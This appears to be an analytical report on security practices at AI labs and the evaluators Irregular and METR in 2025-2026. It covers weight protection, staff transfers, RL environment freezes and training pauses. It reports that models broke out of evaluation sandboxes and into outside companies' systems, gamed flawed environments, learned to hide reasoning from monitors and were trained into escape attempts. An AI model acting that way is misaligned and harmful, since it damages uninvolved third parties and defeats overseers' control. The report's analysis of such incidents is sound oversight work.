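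OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed the company to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules because they would place similar burdens on its American competitors. The proposal could still be right, but its details would matter because a large lab can absorb a 20 percent monitoring overhead more easily than a small one.

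An agreement among labs would suit OpenAI's largest planned RL run better than its September halt. The halt followed a fault in one company's network, which gave other labs no reason to stop, and waiting for them to agree would only have prolonged the danger. The risks of the RL run depend on how capable the model becomes, and every lab has a reason to go ahead with such a run if it believes the others will.

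Shared rules would also need someone outside the lab to check that it was ready to restart. OpenAI judged its environment safe enough to resume RL training in August, and a model got out about six weeks later. An outside reviewer might have missed the same gap, but would have had less reason to hurry.

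## Anthropic's security measures and staff transfers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic started tightening access to its research systems more than a year before OpenAI's emergency. It adopted a stricter standard for protecting model weights in May 2025, and in April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. It also paused some training after its models broke into outside systems during evaluations. Much of what Anthropic gave up was staff time, which is harder for outsiders to count than OpenAI's stopped runs.

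### The ASL-3 standard of May 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

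The security part of ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. It covered criminal groups, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. It did not cover states that single out Anthropic, or about ten other groups of similar strength.

Under version 2.2 of the policy, if a model required ASL-3 security and Anthropic did not have it in place, Anthropic had to pause training of any model at least as capable until it did. It could use temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, if they gave the same assurance. Because a pause could have stopped research, research teams had a direct interest in whether the security team was ready and in how strict the standard was.

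Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main controls. An employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and Anthropic uses Claude to help with routine reviews to shorten engineers' waits. Anthropic says these code rules do not significantly slow engineering, but gives no measurement.

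According to the same document, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security. In May 2025 the share was 5.2 percent, near the bottom of that range. The count includes "security-adjacent" roles, which Anthropic does not define, so the number of full-time security specialists may have been lower.

Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, along with better tracking of how promptly staff resolve them. It did not say how many exceptions there were or which teams had them, but labs rarely acknowledge such a backlog in public.

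### Why a limit on outgoing data protects weights

Most of the controls followed practice at other security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considered its limit on the rate of outgoing data more experimental. The limit relies on model weights being far larger than most research results, not on any judgment of whether a transfer is legitimate.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and exports are limited to 1 megabyte per second. A thief would need 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days, to copy the weights. A researcher exporting a 50-megabyte file of scores and sample answers would wait 50 seconds.

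| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes of weights | 20 gigabytes of detailed logs | 50 megabytes of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes | 20 seconds | Under a second |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 3.3 minutes | Half a second |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 33 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 50 seconds |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 231 days | 2.3 days | 8 minutes |

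These rates are invented because Anthropic has not published its own. The middle column shows that interpretability researchers would object first. They may record huge amounts of a model's internal activity, and at the strictest limits they would have to analyse the recordings inside the secure environment and export only a summary. A limit shared by the whole cluster would also cause queues. If the limit were 1 megabyte per second and a hundred researchers each exported 50 megabytes at once, the last file would take 83 minutes to arrive.

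The limit gives the security team time to notice a theft but doesn't stop one by itself, so the 23 days only help if somebody responds within them. At OpenAI, forbidden internet access went on for nearly six weeks without a known response, long enough to move about 3.5 terabytes at 1 megabyte per second. A thief might also need less than the full file. If the useful part of the weights is a tenth of their apparent size, as RAND advised labs to assume, copying it would take just over two days instead of 23.

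In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary". It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting the limits was still immediately useful because engineers first had to find out what data was leaving Anthropic's systems and why, much as Google's engineers had to before moving staff to a new network. Anthropic also sees the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

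### Which insiders the standard had to stop

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from this requirement. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision" in the policy's update log.

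How minor it was depends on a footnote in which Anthropic defined two kinds of insider. A basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The distinction is based on permissions rather than skill, so a researcher who knows nothing about stealing data would count as sophisticated if they could request access.

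Critics pointed out that this could include a large share of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. They also thought the change weakened the protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that isn't secure against the employee may not be secure against the criminals. They objected to the timing too, because if Anthropic's controls already met the old standard, it had little obvious reason to lower it in the week before the standard took effect.

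ASL-3 was meant to address two dangers. For weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and thought a general way around the safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. It reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model would not change that risk much. The other danger was a model able to do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. Anthropic's main concern there was that the model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require a theft.

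The argument about weapons is reasonable for a model like Claude Opus 4 if stolen weights stay with the thief. Critics replied that the weights could spread widely, because a valuable model also attracts thieves with other motives. The argument about research is weaker, because a stolen model that can do a junior researcher's job would help a less careful developer catch up, whatever its effect inside Anthropic. Critics added that the security standard had to remain adequate for every later model up to the next threshold, and that theft would matter more by then.

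A later dispute concerned the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that model weights are only as safe as the computers that hold them, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies even at those companies. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of its cloud environments and that it had made no exceptions for them. In the discussion, one critic estimated that a broad reading of "sophisticated insider" would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee had understood the phrase to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the text was broader.

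The change was in effect an exception written into the rule, but it lacked the limits that make an exception safe. It applied to everyone who works closely with the weights, and it had no end date. Strict insider controls would slow these people's work the most, so the change spared research from the most disruptive part of the standard. No public evidence shows that Anthropic made the change for that reason.

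Anthropic did not remove any controls when it narrowed its promise. Researchers still needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and Anthropic said in its 22 May announcement that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The change mostly affected accountability, because Anthropic could now meet its standard without showing that those defences worked.

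Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and judged that ASL-3 had proved feasible overall. The new version sets out future security goals in a roadmap. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on extreme security, the kind of work that Security Labs does, and Anthropic recorded on 2 April that it had launched them.

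### The company-wide push of April 2026

That month, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, this work took priority over everything else where necessary, including research. No OpenAI or Anthropic job posting gives security engineers such authority, so this effort is the best public evidence that a lab's security team has had it, at least for a few months and presumably with senior management's backing.

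Anthropic gives three reasons for acting when it did. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves. Its staff were using so many autonomous agents that access rules designed for people were no longer suitable. It was also adding infrastructure faster than a fixed-size security team could cover, and it borrowed staff to address this last problem.

Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

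Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked in each of the three fields, how many researchers moved or how long each person stayed. As a rough comparison, a company with 5.2 percent of its employees in security would need nearly 2,900 employees to have 150 security staff. If all 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, they did about 29 engineer-years of work. At the salaries Anthropic advertises for security software engineers, that would cost between $9 million and $14 million before equity. The features they would otherwise have built may well have been worth more.

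The engineers and their colleagues reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. They set computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. They also retired old configurations and some shared internal services. Retiring shared services looks wise in retrospect, since OpenAI's models reached the internet that summer through a shared package server.

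Anthropic had planned several of these measures since at least October 2024, when it described removing permanent, high-privilege access to weights and giving researchers good tools that don't need direct access to them. Eighteen months later it was still reducing permanent access. It may have removed the most dangerous permissions early and left a long list of minor ones, or it may have kept putting research and products ahead of this work until managers halted other projects. The need for a company-wide push makes the second explanation more likely, at least for some of the permissions.

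Default deny would have changed researchers' routines the most. A researcher starting an RL run can no longer assume that the cluster can reach an outside package repository or dataset. How much this slows researchers depends on how many destinations Anthropic approved in advance and how quickly it decides on new ones. Anthropic hasn't published either figure or said who can grant an exception.

Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. As with Google's temporary exceptions, a condition works better than a date because a team can't meet it just by waiting. But Anthropic has not published the criteria or said who judged whether a team had met them, and a team eager to return to its own projects would have reason to interpret them loosely. Anthropic also doesn't say what happened to the teams that hadn't finished.

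### The freeze on RL environments

Also in April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and the rules for scoring the result. Researchers were producing environments faster than Anthropic could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems began to accumulate faster than staff could fix them.

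Anthropic had already seen warning signs in its training runs. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had learned to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and a reward for honesty had encouraged it to add excessive disclaimers. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning in some runs, which might teach the model to hide its real reasoning from monitors.

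During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the software behind the environments while the owners tested and repaired the environments themselves. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix. Some rewarded cheating, and others were misconfigured or contained tasks that didn't work. Anthropic put them back only after repairs, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before researchers could use it in a run.

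As at OpenAI, flawed tasks can be a security risk as well as a quality-control problem. To test the link, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that invited cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

The experiment supports the link, though it probably exaggerates the effect. Anthropic chose all 80 environments because they were flawed, whereas somewhat over a tenth of its normal mix was flagged. Another AI model also simulated the results of every action, so the actions had no real consequences.

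Training may have continued during the freeze, because researchers could presumably still use environments that had passed inspection. The freeze most hurt people with new environments to add, who faced a month's delay and then a stricter review, though they also got time to fix faults that would otherwise have spoiled later runs. The February rollback set work back only three days because staff noticed the problem quickly. A fault discovered at the end of a long run could cause a much longer setback.

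The rebuilt process still relied on human reviewers who were tired or hurried. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. This should catch more faults but will also make researchers wait for more environments that turn out to be fine.

### The pauses in training

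On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier given an assurance that it would not need to.

The pause lasted several weeks and covered higher-risk RL environments for models that Anthropic had not yet released. Engineers used the time to build a classifier, a program meant to detect attempts to probe or escape the environment. A similar classifier that Anthropic had built for evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic needed a modified version for training, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it could learn to avoid detection.

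By the end of August most RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were waiting for human review, and others for a better version of the classifier. Five months after the push began, Anthropic was also still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This kind of loose access, which nobody requests or approves, is rarely mentioned in public.

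*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two companies' pauses. Anthropic's lasted longer than OpenAI's two weeks but applied only to the riskier environments, so it may have delayed less research overall. Neither company has published how many runs it stopped.

| When in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped or delayed | For how long | Condition for resuming |
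|---|---|---|---|
| April | Changes to production RL environments | About a month | New certification for repaired environments |
| From April | Most new product features | Until early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team |
| After the July disclosures | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | A new classifier or a manual review |
| November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

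The last delay slows research the most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November. The aim was to improve alignment and the security of the weights, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference, the teams that make models more capable, to other projects, including alignment. In the April transfers, most of the staff in the published figures came from product teams.

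Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. This condition resembles the exit criteria of April, but Amodei and his colleagues will be judging their own progress while a major training run is on hold until they decide.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although labs usually fear that such delays will cost them money and investors. One market reaction doesn't prove that caution benefits labs financially, and investors may have been responding to something else. Nolan also noted mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, so the company needed to repair its reputation as well as secure its systems.

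### What temporary transfers can replace

Temporarily transferred engineers suit projects with a clear end, such as removing old accounts, making services verify each other and retiring an obsolete system. These take many hours once and much less afterwards. Product engineers may do some of this work better than security specialists because they know which services depend on what they are switching off. They also take what they learned back to their own teams, where they could act as informal security champions. Anthropic does not say whether it asked them to take on that role.

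Borrowed engineers help less with work that continues after they leave. The hypothetical lab described earlier grants 20 exceptions a month, renews 80 percent of them at each expiry and has 250 open after two years. If each review takes two hours, 150 borrowed engineers could review all 250 in an afternoon. If they closed every one and returned to their products, and the lab kept granting and renewing exceptions at the old rates, it would have 177 open a year later, about 70 percent of the original backlog.

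To keep the number down, the lab would have to change the rates, either by building tools that make exceptions unnecessary or by permanently assigning someone to refuse them. Anthropic built some lasting controls. Default deny stays in force after the engineers leave, although somebody still has to maintain the list of approved destinations. Monitoring needs even more ongoing work, because people must investigate alerts at any hour and adjust the system for each new model.

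Anthropic needed a second large staff transfer within eight months of the first. This could mean that its permanent security teams are too small for the work, or that its models had become dangerous enough to need much more security work. An update to the 5.2 percent figure would help to show which. If the share of permanent security staff has risen well above 5 percent since May 2025, the transfers look like a temporary measure until new employees arrived, but if it hasn't, Anthropic has been using emergency transfers to do routine work.

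The August post contains almost no measured results. It includes how many engineers moved and what share of environments had problems, but these figures measure effort and faults found. It omits how many accounts lost standing access, how many exceptions remain and how long a researcher now waits for a new connection. Without such figures from before and after the push, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much safer it made the company's clusters or how much research it delayed.

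Anthropic's overall pace doesn't show how much the security push slowed research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. The push evidently didn't halt research, but progress might have been even faster without it, and AI tools may have hidden any slowdown by speeding up everything else. At double speed, a six-week delay also loses as much progress as Anthropic would have made in twelve weeks a year earlier. The speed estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

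The clearest evidence about the security push's results is Anthropic's statement that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest evaluation incident occurred in April 2026, the month the push began, and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic maintains that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, which is fair with respect to its clusters. But the security team chose where to send its extra staff, and it sent too few to the places where outsiders were testing Anthropic's least restricted models.

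Monitoring inside the company was also incomplete, covering most but not all of the ways staff used frontier agents by the end of August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, discusses the security of weights, the sandboxes used in training and the limitations of this monitoring. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

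In a smaller case in April, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

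## Security at outside evaluators: Irregular and METR

Labs rely partly on outside organisations to test their models before release, and these evaluators make their own trade-offs between speed and security. Two of them had security failures in 2026. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, ran hacking tests in environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Attackers obtained an access key belonging to METR, a non-profit, after a researcher put it on a personal server.

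Irregular has roughly 45 employees and has raised about $80 million, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some other testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that labs grant this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator may therefore hesitate to ask for an extra day to check its network.

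### Who was supposed to check the network

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models reached the internet and then broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Irregular had built the environments for all six. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access.

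Neither company has named a person or team whose job was to check the isolation. Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic wrote a prompt describing their network without verifying the description. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had never been set up for these tests. He also cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

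Both explanations could be true, but the remedies differ. If the companies misunderstood each other, they need a shared record of how each test is set up, which Irregular now plans to create. But if somebody skipped a setting, a shared record could repeat the error. Trying to open an outside connection from inside the environment before the first run would have caught either mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

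### Why neither company noticed

Irregular sometimes provides internet access deliberately to make a test more realistic, so an employee who saw outside traffic would have had to know what the two companies had agreed for that test to tell whether it was a fault. Logs from hacking tests are also full of suspicious activity, and Irregular says most monitoring tools flag the legitimate attacks too. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

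Anthropic wrote in August that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. A reviewer who checked a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs and recognised every problem would have about a 6 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of finding at least one of the six bad runs. The chance rises to 47 percent if the reviewer checks a tenth of the runs, and to 98 percent if they check half. A connection test doesn't depend on picking one of the bad runs, because the connection was presumably open in every run of a misconfigured environment, even if the model never used it.

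The short turnaround also made careful reading harder. The runs involved in the incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If a 34-hour run begins at the start of a 48-hour job, staff have 14 hours left to read the transcript, analyse the results and report to the lab.

Anthropic's own review then repeated part of the original mistake by covering only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic disclosed in September that staff gathering transcripts for METR in August had found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January 2026. At least one of Irregular's environments had therefore been open to the internet about six months before the July review. Because it lacked a reliable record of which runs had a connection, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million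 that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

Live monitoring can work even when a test is supposed to look like an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond their task. AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those involved. Detection three days into the evaluation is still slow, but far better than six months.

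### One supplier and four labs

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 4 August. On 6 August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had done something similar. Gizmodo quoted Meta as saying it had learned of this from Irregular. The model was an unreleased version of Muse Spark 1.1, which Irregular had tested in early July. Meta's security staff later reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity, EconoTimes reported. In September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

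Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that this was mainly a failure of supplier management, not a case of four labs losing control of four models. That seems right about the open connection but less convincing about what the models did next. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in September it concluded that its models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. Even so, a properly closed network would have protected the outside companies whether the models were reckless or confused.

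Sharing a supplier exposed four competitors to the same error. It also meant Irregular could warn the others within days of Anthropic finding the problem.

Irregular's public account leaves the extent of the problem unclear. The company traced it to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, the fault was probably in how Irregular prepared its tests generally. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that the account gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria that outsiders could use to check them, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Six weeks before Google's confirmation, Irregular had also declined to say whether the flaw affected any other clients, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular,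 firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

### The new testing rules

Irregular responded by cutting off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor for *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming, it asked every organisation that tests them with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

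- The sandbox has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model. Somebody verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the main runs, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The evaluator confirms that each task is solvable.
- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed, and tells the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
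- A monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise watches each run and ends it if the model exceeds them.

The change to the prompt is small but sensible, because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, whereas a statement that there is no internet would then be false. The instruction can't replace isolation, though. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government published in November 2026, warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

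These checks take time that evaluators often don't have. Anthropic's published practices do not mention longer deadlines, so an evaluator with three days may have to run fewer simulations or rush the checks. Anthropic still allows internet access for some tests, but first works with the evaluator to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far. OpenAI promised in August to review how it assesses such requests and agrees on the scope of outside tests. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

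### METR's four data categories

METR's trouble started with work that it had deliberately kept easy. In its August report on two security incidents, METR (2026) sorted its data and access keys into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Published | Test results and transcripts already released |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and keys to those models |
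| Sensitive model access | Results from unreleased models, hidden model reasoning, and keys to models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | How labs build and train models, release dates, and labs' internal incidents |

METR keeps sensitive model access and highly sensitive information behind strict internal barriers. It tries to minimise friction for everything else, so that a researcher testing a public model doesn't have to follow rules meant to protect a lab's secrets.

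In March 2026, a researcher who had no access to the sensitive categories was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The server held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet and meant to require a login, but a fault in the application, which AI had largely written, left it open to anyone for several days. Attackers stole the key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

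That is about $29,000 a day, but it was hard to notice amid METR's ordinary work. Its evaluations use a lot of computing power, and its tests of unreleased models produce so many strange errors about usage limits that staff had learned to discount them. At the time, METR's internal dashboard did not show all users which requests had hit those limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no large bill to alert staff, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

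Monitoring total spending would have been of limited use anyway. If an evaluator's normal usage varied between $20,000 and $80,000 a day, an extra $29,000 could easily look like another experiment. But if the key belonged to one researcher who normally used $500 a day, the same theft would increase that researcher's usage almost sixtyfold. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and monitors keys for unusual use.

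In February, a month before the theft, METR (2026) published a description of its security controls, which included approved devices, a list of permitted programs, central logging and annual outside testing. METR also held a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor had assessed the design of its controls. But many of these controls protected METR's own computers and services and were of little use on a server that METR didn't manage.

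In a separate incident in May, an independent security researcher found and reported a flaw in METR's public website for viewing transcripts. The flaw could have given outsiders access to a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only generic material, but staff had accidentally included some sensitive model data. Attackers were probing METR's systems around the same time, though METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data. Light rules for less sensitive data are safe only if people sort the data correctly, and a busy researcher can easily put a file in the wrong place.

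METR's response to the attackers also interrupted its work. After a tip-off, it switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It has not said how long the shutdown lasted.

### What METR changed

Researchers at METR now need a security review before they make an application public. METR also clarified and expanded its rules on putting its keys or data on outside machines. Since the rules needed clarifying, the researcher could reasonably have thought the personal server was allowed, and may not have used it as a deliberate workaround.

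By the end of July, METR had hired a security lead and bought more help from Calif, an outside security firm. It was also planning to hire a full-time security engineer. METR's undated job advertisement, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, probably describes that position. The engineer would build sandboxes, manage permissions for people and agents, review code and work through a backlog of known flaws. That is a lot for one person, especially if METR also has the engineer review researchers' applications.

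The advertised salary is $328,000 to $579,000. The maximum is higher than in any of the OpenAI and Anthropic postings discussed earlier, and roughly equals the value of the stolen credits. METR can probably afford it, since it says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. A smaller evaluator might not be able to compete with the labs for the same engineers.

A reviewer would probably have helped METR, because one person looking at the researcher's application might have spotted the fault. Irregular already specialised in security, so extra engineers would have made little difference unless one of them was responsible for testing the network. It needed a clear agreement with each client about who would do that testing.

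### What separation protected

Neither failure reached the labs' most sensitive systems. Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The METR researcher's key worked only for publicly available models. This separation limited what the lab or the evaluator could lose, and METR lost only free credits.

The separation gave much less protection to the companies that Claude attacked. They had not agreed to take part in a test, and the two that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. The model was running without its usual safeguards, so it was dangerous even without access to Anthropic's secrets. Anthropic conceded that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk, which may explain why Anthropic and the outside evaluator checked it so lightly.

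Evaluators are also gaining access to more valuable information. Between March and June 2026, when both of its security incidents occurred, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An intruder who got past METR's internal barriers might have learned about four competitors at once. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the Irregular incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. Outside investigators need that access to investigate properly, but it makes METR a more attractive target while it is still building its security team.

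## How many security engineers other technology companies employ

Surveys of other technology companies give a rough standard for judging how many security staff a lab needs. In the most detailed one, the typical large company had about 0.7 software security specialists for every 100 developers. Figures like this leave out most of the staff who watch networks, manage logins and respond to attacks, though people often quote them as if they covered a company's whole security team.

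### Software security groups in BSIMM

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a recurring study of how companies secure the software they write. It began with nine companies in 2008. Assessors interview each participant and record which security activities it carries out. The newest edition, the *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) from the software security company Black Duck, covers 111 organisations with about 223,700 developers, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*.

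Black Duck's public summary of that edition has no staffing ratios, so the figures below come from Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), which covers 130 firms. They count full-time members of each firm's software security group, the people whose job is to make its software secure. Some groups are central and others are part of engineering, so the count can include engineers who work outside a central security team.

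| Firms | Mean per 100 developers | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 130 | 3.87 | 1.38 | 0.02 | 51.43 |
| 66 firms with 700 or more developers | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 14.87 |
| 64 firms with fewer than 700 | 6.19 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 51.43 |

The mean is nearly three times the median because a few firms have extremely high ratios. The highest is equivalent to 18 specialists for 35 developers. Without the top ten firms the mean falls to 2.09, which implies that those ten average about 25 specialists per 100 developers. The mean also gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Small firms tend to have high ratios because a single hire raises the ratio so much. One specialist at a company with 25 developers gives a ratio of 4.

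Together, the 130 firms had about 3,600 security specialists and 270,000 developers, or 1.3 specialists per 100 developers. But one company employed 892 of those specialists, about a quarter of the total. For a large lab, the median among large firms, 0.69 per 100, is probably the fairest guide to what is normal.

Even that may be a little high for the industry as a whole. Every firm in BSIMM14 has a software security group and chose to have its work assessed, and companies that neglect security are unlikely to volunteer.

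Eighty of the 130 firms, about 62 percent, also had security champions. These 7,500 champions outnumbered the full-time specialists by two to one, which makes one of the survey's headline figures easy to misread. In announcing the next edition, Black Duck (2025) referred to 11,100 "security professionals" supporting 270,000 developers, or 4.1 per 100 developers. BSIMM14 gives the same total of 11,100, but as the sum of specialists and part-time champions. The number of firms had fallen from 130 to 121 by the next edition, so Black Duck may have reused the old totals.

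### Security budgets

The best recent source on security as a whole is the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), a budget survey by IANS, a research firm, and Artico Search, an executive recruiter. It draws on responses from 587 heads of security between April and August 2025. Of these, 88 percent were in the United States, and 42 percent worked in finance or technology. More than a quarter of the companies had annual revenue below $400 million.

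On average, security took 10.9 percent of information technology spending and 0.69 percent of revenue. Staff accounted for 39 percent of the security budget, software for 29 percent and outsourcing for 12 percent. Security teams, including contractors, grew by 7 percent, the slowest rate in five years.

Only 11 percent of the respondents considered their teams adequately staffed, and 53 percent called them understaffed. Even among those with teams of 100 or more, just 22 percent said they had enough people. These answers may overstate the shortage, because heads of security have an interest in saying they need more staff, and IANS and Artico Search encourage them to use the results in budget requests. Still, the industry average may not be a safe level for a lab to match, since most of the security chiefs surveyed think they are short of people.

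The summary does not give a ratio of security staff to employees, but its averages allow a rough estimate of team size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend $69 million on security, including about $27 million on staff. That would pay for 128 people at $210,000 each, the median salary on the job board mentioned earlier, but only 67 at $400,000, which is closer to what Anthropic offers. A lab that pays more per person can therefore spend as much as its peers and still have a much smaller team.

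### Why published ratios disagree

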